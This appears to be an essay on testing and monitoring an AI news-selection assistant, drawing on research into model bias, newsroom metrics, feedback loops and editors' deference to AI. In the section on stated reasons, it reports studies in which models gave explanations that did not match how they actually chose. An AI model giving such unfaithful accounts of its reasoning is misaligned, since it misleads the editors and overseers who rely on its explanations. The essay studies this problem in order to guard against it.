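Agreement scores penalize an assistant for choosing a good story that the editors hadn't thought of, but a blind comparison can give it credit. The newsroom shows an editor two sets of three stories from the same agenda, one chosen by the assistant and the other by a colleague, and asks which is better. If the assistant's set wins about half the time, editors like its choices about as much as a colleague's. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the newsroom couldn't tell a slightly better assistant from a slightly worse one.

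Both sets should use the same plain wording, or the assistant may win with livelier pitches. The judge also shouldn't have ranked that agenda before. Bao and colleagues found that scientists were more willing to pursue an AI-generated hypothesis if it resembled their own, and editors may likewise favor choices that resemble their own.

A single overall verdict can hide serious faults. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that scientists judged GPT-5.2's peer reviews to be at least as good as those of the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6 percent of papers. The AI reviewers raised significant issues more often than the best human reviewers, but they also made more wrong or unclear points. Editors should therefore judge individual stories as well as choose a set.

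### Changing one detail

The newsroom can test whether a detail influences the assistant by changing only that detail. Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) gave language models three articles about each of 3,855 news events, from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and asked them to choose one. Swapping the outlets' names without changing the articles noticeably changed the choices. Most of the larger models favored articles labeled as coming from left-leaning or centrist outlets, and telling them not to favor any source did little to stop this.

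The newsroom has to decide in advance which details shouldn't matter. Relying on an outlet's name may be prejudice, or the name may be fair evidence of how carefully someone checked the facts. The test also needs pairs in which the changed detail should matter, because an assistant that ignored both kinds of detail would pass without them. Changing the council member's political party shouldn't affect how newsworthy the assistant considers the liquor license story, but making the restaurant owner a stranger instead of a brother should.

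Long, McCray and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the News Judgment of Large Language Models*, applied this method to missing-person cases. They told each of eight language models to act as an assignment editor at a newspaper in Charlotte, Minneapolis or Phoenix. In each trial, the model was given 20 fictional cases and chose a fixed number, such as two or four, for in-depth coverage. The researchers randomly assigned the missing people's race and gender, so over many trials, cases that differed in race or gender were otherwise alike.

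Seven of the eight models chose people labeled "Black" more often than people labeled "white". GPT-4o chose them about twice as often, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking chose the two groups almost equally often. When only names suggested race, the difference mostly disappeared, though GPT-4o and Mistral Large still showed a small one. When a case had both a name and a label, the strong preference returned.

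The models also differed in ways unrelated to race. Children made up about 75 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices and about 25 percent of o3-mini's, so a newsroom that switches models may change its news values without noticing.

On a later poster, Long and colleagues report that most newer models still preferred cases with Black missing people, and that the preference was again much weaker when only names suggested race. The strength of the preference depended on whether the instructions emphasized equal treatment, social justice or journalistic principles.

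### When the human record is biased

Past coverage would be a poor standard for judging an assistant's answers in these cases. American news media have paid far more attention to missing white women, especially young and middle-class ones, than to other missing people. The journalist Gwen Ifill called this "missing white woman syndrome". An assistant that reproduced this pattern would do well when tested on held-out decisions from past coverage.

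The alternative is equal treatment, where a case's chances of being chosen don't depend on race. Most of the models failed this test, and the historical coverage fails it in the opposite direction. Long and colleagues didn't give the same cases to journalists, so their experiment doesn't show how editors would choose today.

An editor could also argue that race is relevant because other outlets are biased. If those outlets are likely to ignore a missing Black man, one story about him may do more good than a tenth story about a missing white woman. On this view, a preference for Black missing people could be good news judgment. The models probably weren't reasoning this way, since their preference depended heavily on race being explicitly labeled. But they may have needed the label only because they failed to infer race from names.

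A newsroom that accepts this argument can test whether the assistant follows it by saying that three television stations have already covered one of the cases. If the assistant ranks cases to fill gaps in coverage, that case should drop in the ranking, whatever the person's race. If its choices still follow the race label, it is using some other criterion. Paired cases can show that race affected a choice, but the editors still have to decide whether it should have.

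### Whether a stated reason is evidence

Long and colleagues had the models return only case numbers and doubted that asking for explanations would reveal the real reasons. Khan and colleagues' results support that doubt. When asked directly, GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favor news sources with fewer followers on X, but it gave more weight to sources with more followers when choosing between articles.

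A reason is more credible if it helps someone predict the next choice. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models this way. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted how it would answer a similar question, first without seeing the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation provided:

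gain = (accuracy with the reason − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

The council newsroom could have an editor predict the assistant's choices on 100 new pairs of agenda items. If the editor gets 60 right after seeing only the assistant's earlier choices, and 72 right after also reading its reasons, errors fall from 40 to 28, a gain of 30 percent. Mayne and colleagues found gains of 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations another model wrote for the same answer, which suggests that its own explanations contained some information about how it decides.

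But 5 to 15 percent of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation was that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, so the explanation would have misled anyone who relied on it.

Editors' reasons can be just as misleading, as White's were when he trimmed Pegler's columns. It would be unfair to reject the assistant's reasons as possible rationalizations but accept an editor's without checking. The newsroom could test editors the same way, by having a colleague predict their choices with and without seeing their reasons.

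A stated reason can predict someone's choices perfectly without being evidence of good judgment. An assistant that says it ranks items by dollar amount, and does, is completely predictable but will rank the liquor license too low. The editor who says that the police settlement "smells" may be right, even though a colleague can predict almost nothing from that reason.

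## How encoded judgments drift

Suppose the council assistant passes its tests and the newsroom starts using it every night. A year later, its rankings may be worse even if nobody has changed the software. Or they may match the editors' choices better than before while the newspaper gets worse, because the editors have adapted to the assistant. Both are kinds of drift, which is either a growing gap between an encoded judgment and the one it should capture, or a change in people's own judgment caused by the encoding.

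### Four processes and their signs

| Process | Example at the council newsroom | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| The world or the profession changes and the encoding stays the same | The council starts approving data centers, which no old agenda mentions. | The assistant goes wrong mostly on new kinds of item, or editors now rank old agendas differently. |
| Sources adapt to the criteria | The city splits a large contract into small ones that the assistant ignores. | Items cluster just below a threshold, or more of the top-ranked items turn out to be dull. |
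| Editors defer to the assistant | Editors stop reading past its top three. | Editors rarely overrule it, but choose differently when they work without it. |
| The assistant learns from choices it helped to make | Housing stories become slightly more common with each retraining. | A topic's share of coverage keeps rising, but its share of the agendas and of editors' unaided choices doesn't. |

Press officers have always tailored their writing to editors, but a fixed criterion in software is easier to discover by trial and error because the software applies it the same way every night. If the assistant flags contracts above $100,000, a city manager who wants to avoid coverage can split a $270,000 contract into three of $90,000. Sources can exploit a criterion's mistakes much as a model in training can learn to exploit its reward model's mistakes. The newsroom could keep its criteria secret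 to prevent this, but then residents couldn't dispute them.

Deference is harder to detect, because editors will also overrule the assistant less often if it has improved. To distinguish the two, the newsroom can ask editors to re-rank, without the assistant's help, agendas they ranked before it arrived. The new rankings should roughly match the old ones if the assistant has only improved, but will be closer to the assistant's if its rankings have influenced the editors' judgment.

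Editors may also rank old agendas differently because their idea of news has changed for other reasons. Shareability, for example, appeared in Harcup and O'Neill's 2017 list of news values but not in their 2001 list. The newsroom can't tell such a change from deference by the rankings alone, so it has to ask the editors why they changed their minds, and their explanations may be wrong.

### What traffic figures did to newsrooms

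AI assistants are too new for anyone to know how they affect editors over many years. But newsrooms have used traffic figures for much longer, and these reduce readers' choices to a number that editors can watch all day.

In *Web analytics in the workplace* (2015), the sociologist Angèle Christin describes following web journalists in Paris and New York for several years. Editors used live traffic figures to decide which stories to promote or downgrade on the homepage. Some also considered traffic when hiring or promoting writers, and several sites paid writers by the click.

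The same software had very different effects in two newsrooms. In *The Traffic Factories*, Petre (2015) studied two clients of Chartbeat, which sells live traffic data. She conducted 30 interviews at Gawker Media, a network of blogs, and 23 at The New York Times. Gawker displayed its most-read stories on a constantly updating screen, ranked its writers publicly and gave bonuses based on its sites' visitor counts. Traffic had a strong influence there, although writers generally didn't think it limited their editorial freedom. The Times restricted reporters' access to the figures, and its editors seemed to use them mainly to support decisions they had already made.

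Chartbeat also measured how long people spent reading, but almost nobody at Gawker mentioned that figure, according to Tow Center's *The Experience of Working at Gawker*. Staff who frequently checked Chartbeat mostly watched how many people were currently on a page, because this was an early sign that a post would become popular. Giving editors more measures therefore doesn't ensure that they will use more than one.

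Commercial pressure doesn't fully explain the differences between newsrooms. Christin compared an American news site with a French one and found that the French writers were more fixated on clicks, even though the state heavily subsidizes the news media in France (Stanford News, *What this Stanford scholar learned about clickbait will surprise you*, 2018). The French writers saw clicks as a sign of their influence on public debate, while the American writers treated traffic as a technical game that had little to do with their professional identity. With only one site in each country, we can't tell how much of this difference is national, but the comparison suggests that a newsroom can't predict an assistant's effect from the software alone.

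Observation and interviews show how journalists use traffic figures, but not how much the figures change coverage. To measure this, Welbers, Van Atteveldt and colleagues (2016), in *News selection criteria in the digital age*, tested whether clicks predicted later coverage, using six months of print and online articles from five Dutch national newspapers. The storylines of the most-viewed articles were more likely to get follow-up coverage.

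The order of events makes it more plausible that clicks influenced the editors, but doesn't prove that they did. A murder trial that attracts many readers on Monday may also produce a verdict on Thursday, which the paper would have covered anyway. In interviews, the editors said that selecting news by clicks went against professional norms. They may have followed clicks without realizing or admitting it, or they may have been responding to the same events as their readers.

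An experiment can separate these explanations. In *Beaten by Chartbeat?*, Lamot and Van Aelst (2019) asked 136 Belgian political journalists to imagine running their outlet's website and to rank five headlines by prominence. Four headlines stayed the same. The fifth was about either youth unemployment or a popular television show, and gave either good or bad news. Some journalists saw a Chartbeat display showing the fifth headline's traffic rising or falling, and others saw no traffic figures. The table gives the fifth headline's average position, where 5 is the most prominent.

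| Fifth headline | Falling traffic | No traffic figures | Rising traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All versions | 2.46 | 2.67 | 3.00 |
| Television show | 1.38 | 1.64 | 2.52 |
| Bad news | 2.50 | 3.00 | 3.48 |
| Good news | 2.42 | 2.31 | 2.46 |

Rising traffic moved the television story up by almost a full place but barely affected the unemployment story. Lamot and Van Aelst conclude that journalists mainly use traffic as a guide when a story's value is unclear. This would be reassuring for the council newsroom, since most of its stories are more like the unemployment story than the television one.

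However, the experiment is too small to settle this. It had 12 versions, so only about 11 journalists saw each one, and a single headline represented all serious news. The difference between the two subjects was barely statistically significant, and was no longer significant once the analysis included the journalists' experience and exposure to traffic data. Lamot and Van Aelst also cite a 2014 study by Jonathan Bright and Tom Nicholls, which found that sites were less likely to remove their most-read articles from the homepage. That effect was about as strong for serious as for light news, and stronger at quality publications than at popular ones.

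The comparison with other news values also offers limited reassurance, because traffic mattered almost as much as whether the news was bad. Lamot and Van Aelst write that traffic mattered less, but the effect sizes they report are practically equal, at 0.064 for traffic and 0.068 for bad news. Only the difference between serious and light news had a much larger effect, at 0.321.

*News media*, part of an annual report by DPG Media, the publisher of de Volkskrant and Trouw, says some editors initially criticized the company's use of data as "scoreboard journalism". The company replies that it wants loyal subscribers rather than as many clicks as possible. That may be a better target, but a newsroom that pursues it still has to decide how much subscribers' habits should affect its judgment of news.

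### Facebook's curators and Apple's editors

Platforms have encoded news judgment for far larger audiences. In May 2016 the Guardian published leaked guidelines for Facebook's Trending section, a short list of news topics shown beside people's feeds. Software detected topics that many people were posting about, and curators checked and described them. Under the guidelines, curators were to judge a topic's importance partly by whether several large news organizations were leading with it. They could also add topics the software had missed and remove others.

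Some former curators said colleagues had kept conservative news out of the section. Facebook denied any systematic bias, but that August it dismissed the curators and relied more on the software. Within days, the section promoted a false report that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly. Facebook closed the section in 2018.

The software may have worked as designed, because a false report can attract as many posts as a true one. The curators had also judged whether the event had happened, which a count of posts doesn't show. Facebook removed the curators deliberately, so the loss of this check was sudden. A newsroom could lose the same check gradually if its editors keep their jobs but stop questioning the assistant.

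Apple kept both editors and software to select stories for its news app, so the two could be compared. The app had more than 85 million monthly users in early 2019. Editors picked five Top Stories from 100 to 200 pitches a day, while software picked the Trending Stories. In *Auditing News Curation Systems*, Bandy and Diakopoulos (2019) collected both lists for 62 days with a program that operated a simulated iPhone.

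They first checked whether one phone was enough. Setting its simulated location to each of the 50 state capitals did not change the Trending Stories. They also paid people around the country to take screenshots at the same moment, and none of the 83 usable screenshots had a headline that only one person saw.

| | Top Stories, chosen by editors | Trending Stories, chosen by software |
|---|---|---|
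| New stories per day | 20 | 51 |
| Average time on display | 7.2 hours | 2.9 hours |
| Different sources | 87 | 83 |
| Share from the most common source | 9.8% | 16.1% |
| Share from the three most common sources | 23.7% | 45.2% |

The two sections drew on almost the same number of sources, but the software depended much more heavily on a few. It also favored stories about celebrities such as Kate Middleton and Justin Bieber, while the editors chose more news about policy and other countries. The editors sometimes picked a regional paper for a regional story, which the software never did.

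Some of this difference was probably intentional, since a section called "Trending" should contain what is popular. The audit covers only two months, so it doesn't show whether either section was drifting. But the method needs no cooperation from Apple, so an outsider could repeat it every year to see whether the software's dependence on a few sources grows or shrinks.

The audit also mentions an incentive for sources to adapt. Apple's editors featured an article only if the publisher had prepared it in Apple's own format, so publishers that wanted to reach Apple's readers had to meet a requirement unrelated to newsworthiness.

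### Predictions that change what they predict

A performative prediction is one that influences the outcome it predicts. Juan Carlos Perdomo and three colleagues introduced the term to machine learning in 2020, but the worry is much older. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that a widely trusted economic forecast must change what people do, and so make itself wrong. Three later scholars answered that a forecaster can, in principle, find a prediction that stays correct after people react to it, according to *Performative Prediction* (2023).

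Their answer requires only that people's reactions don't jump suddenly as the prediction changes. Let *p* be the assistant's predicted probability that the paper will cover a liquor license, and let *f*(*p*) be the actual probability once editors have seen that prediction. At *p* = 0, the actual probability can't be lower than the prediction, and at *p* = 1 it can't be higher. If *f* is continuous, some prediction between 0 and 1 must match the actual probability.

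For example, suppose editors covered 10 percent of liquor licenses before the assistant arrived. They now see its predictions and are partly swayed by them:

actual probability = 0.10 + 0.6 × predicted probability

The assistant starts by predicting that the editors will cover 10 percent of licenses, as in the archive, and they cover 16 percent. After retraining, it predicts 16 percent, and they cover 19.6 percent. Both figures keep rising, by less each time, until they settle at 25 percent and the prediction is exactly right. We can't conclude from this accuracy that 25 percent of licenses deserve a story.

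If the editors deferred completely, the actual probability would equal whatever the assistant predicted, so an assistant that gave licenses a 1 percent chance would be as accurate as one that gave them 90 percent. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves a much more general result. Social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions affect them, but such predictions are often undesirable.

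A useful prediction can also turn out wrong because people act on it. If a traffic app predicts a jam, drivers may avoid that road and prevent the jam. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who uses a prediction of illness to prevent the illness. The assistant might warn that the paper is about to miss the police settlement. If an editor then assigns a reporter and the paper covers the story, the prediction turns out wrong. A developer who scores the assistant only on accuracy would count this useful warning as a mistake.

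Researchers distinguish a model's error on old data from its performative risk, its error on the data that arise once people use it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers optimize a model and its use then changes the data. This cycle overlaps with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. But a prediction can change people's behavior even if nobody is trying to do well on any measure.

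### A loop that nobody chose

The license example settled at 25 percent because the editors kept some judgment of their own. A loop can drift much further if the assistant learns only from choices it influenced.

Suppose 20 percent of the paper's council stories are about housing. The assistant ranks housing slightly higher than the editors would, and they often go along with it. They then retrain it on what they published, and each retraining multiplies the odds that a story is about housing by 1.1. Odds are a share divided by the rest, so a 20 percent share has odds of 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. After *n* rounds:

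odds = 0.25 × 1.1ⁿ

| Rounds of retraining | Odds | Housing's share of stories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.28 | 22% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 29% |
| 10 | 0.65 | 39% |
| 20 | 1.68 | 63% |

Each round moves the share by only about two percentage points, which an editor could easily attribute to changes in the news. If the newsroom retrains every month, housing's share will nearly double in less than a year without anyone deciding that it should. The loop would eventually end because the paper would run out of housing items to cover, but by then it would have pushed out many other stories.

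Readers' behavior can also create a feedback loop. Trilling, Dubèl and colleagues (2024) point out in *What is Popular Gets More Popular?* that "most read" lists and phone alerts can make popular articles more popular still. The loop can be particularly misleading when an outlet draws conclusions about a whole group of readers. Martin Schori, who led work on AI at the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, noticed that women read little of its politics coverage. He thinks the way the newspaper covered politics probably put them off. A system that concluded instead that women don't like politics would show them fewer political stories. They would then read even fewer, and the next round of data would seem to confirm the system's conclusion.

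### Editors who stop checking

Schori's remark comes from the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, for which Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries. Almost all the newsrooms relied on people to check what AI produced, but several interviewees described signs that this check was weakening. Ibrahim Shehu, editor-in-chief of the Media Trust Group in Nigeria, said many young people in the newsroom were "not thinking a lot" because they wanted to use AI to finish quickly.

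Sharma also describes a 2026 working paper by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave on "cognitive surrender," their term for the tendency to leave judgment and responsibility to AI. In three studies totaling 1,372 participants, people adopted an AI's answers even when the researchers had deliberately made them wrong. Access to the AI also made participants more confident, whether or not its answers were right.

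Editors might resist better, because they have years of practice and can be proud of disagreeing. But a wrong ranking is harder to notice than a wrong answer. If the assistant ranks the road-salt contract as tonight's top story, an editor will probably notice something odd. But if it puts the water rates third and the liquor license fourth, the list looks sensible, and the editor may never consider the reverse order. The editors in the Ohio card experiment seemed to accept much of the mix they received, even though nobody had told them that software recommended it.

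People are more likely to defer when they are tired. Sannuta Raghu, who leads work on AI products at the Indian news outlet Scroll, told Sharma that examining AI-assisted work "with this fine-tooth comb" was wearing people out. Scroll now limits how much of it staff have to review. The council newsroom could do the same by asking editors to check one agenda thoroughly instead of approving five. It would then have to leave the other four meetings to a reporter or accept an unchecked ranking.

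### When a change is a revision

Some changes in news judgment are corrections rather than drift, and preventing all change would preserve old faults. David Caswell, who worked at the BBC during Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, told Sharma that the newsroom hadn't noticed that half the country was furious with the status quo. He blames this on its staff all living inside the M25, the motorway around London.

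A change counts as a legitimate revision if someone can explain what changed and why, and other people have a chance to object. By this standard, the rise of housing to 39 percent of stories is drift. The editors could still turn it into a revision by looking at the figures, discussing the town's rents and deciding that housing deserves this much space. They would then have a reason that a resident could dispute, even though the original rise was an accident.

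An encoding can also change the people who judge it. Christin and Petre (2020), in *Making Peace with Metrics*, describe how journalists who had seen traffic figures as a threat to their profession gradually came to accept them. Some argued that clicks were a form of democratic feedback, and others that popular stories paid for serious ones. The study draws on 177 interviews and hundreds of hours of observation, mostly from 2011 to 2015, and on later industry writing.

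These are real arguments, and a newsroom can check its accounts to see whether popular stories pay for serious ones. But journalists had a motive to find good reasons for accepting the figures, because news organizations were short of money and journalists could no longer ignore the figures. Their acceptance is therefore weak evidence that the change improved the news.

The council newsroom will have the same problem if its editors look at the housing figure and approve of it. It could show the year's coverage to an editor from another town and to some residents, along with a list of the stories that housing displaced. These reviewers won't be neutral, but they won't have spent the year reading the assistant's rankings. If they object to what the paper missed, the newsroom's editors should reconsider their approval.

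### Safeguards and their costs

The simplest way to detect changes in editors' judgment is to have them judge the same cases again. Twice a year, each editor could rank 30 old agendas without seeing the assistant's rankings or their own earlier ones. At five minutes per agenda, this would take two and a half hours each time. Editors are inconsistent, so a small change is weak evidence that their judgment has shifted. If each editor picks three stories per agenda, or 90 in all, a fall from 70 to 60 percent in the share matching their original picks could easily be chance.

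Old agendas also become less useful as council business changes. If none of the 30 mentions a data center, the assistant could do well on all of them and still misjudge a data center proposal that is next week's most important item. The newsroom should keep some old agendas to compare results over time and add recent ones at each session.

A second safeguard is to make some decisions without the assistant and include them in its training data. This can slow or even stop the housing loop. The table is based on the assumption that editors working alone still devote 20 percent of stories to housing, while the rest of the training data continues to multiply the odds by 1.1.

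| Share of training decisions made without the assistant | Housing after ten rounds | Housing in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 31% | 41% |
| 20% | 27% | 28% |
| 50% | 22% | 22% |

If editors make one decision in five independently, housing levels off at 28 percent. They then have to read one agenda in five themselves and may miss something the assistant would have flagged. The newsroom should choose those meetings at random, because editors who can choose will probably turn the assistant off on quiet nights. Editors also shouldn't look at the assistant's ranking until they have finished. If they have already picked up its bias toward housing, their independent decisions will share it, and the drift will be larger than the table shows.

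The newsroom can also log each time an editor overrules the assistant. This takes little effort, and a cluster of corrections about data centers would reveal a gap in the assistant's judgment within weeks. But a long period without corrections could mean either that the assistant is ranking stories well or that editors have stopped checking. To test this, a developer could occasionally move a dull item into the top three and see whether anyone removes it. The editors should agree to this in advance, and someone has to restore the correct ranking before the paper assigns its reporters. The test measures only whether editors catch obvious mistakes.

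A log of corrections can also distort what it measures. Christin noticed that newsrooms first collected traffic data to study their audience and ended up using it to judge journalists. Editors will make fewer corrections if managers treat frequent corrections as a sign that an editor is slow or difficult, and they may make pointless ones if managers reward them. The newsroom should therefore keep the log out of staff evaluations.

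Even with logs of single decisions, editors can still miss a slow change. James Fletcher, who leads work on responsible AI at the BBC, gives the example of translations that use male pronouns too often, which nobody can detect from one text but which becomes obvious across 10,000. The council newsroom could compare each topic's share of coverage with its share of the agendas every three months. A widening gap for housing, for example, wouldn't prove that anything is wrong, since the council may be discussing housing more seriously than before, but the editors could then read a sample of the housing stories and the items they displaced.

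Finally, whenever the newsroom changes a criterion, it should write down the date, the reason and the effect it expects. An entry might read, "March 3: rank contracts by their combined value per supplier, because the city has started splitting them. We expect to flag about two more a month. Review in September." If the assistant flags 30 more a month instead, the editors will know something has gone wrong. If the city later stops splitting contracts, they will know why the rule exists and can remove it.

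Such records take time to keep, and some of the reasons in them will be pretexts. Editors may also put off a sensible change to avoid writing it up. A short form would reduce this problem, and the newsroom could let editors try a change for two weeks before justifying it. The trial would need a firm end date, because otherwise the assistant could be retrained on the trial's results before anyone had decided whether to keep the change.
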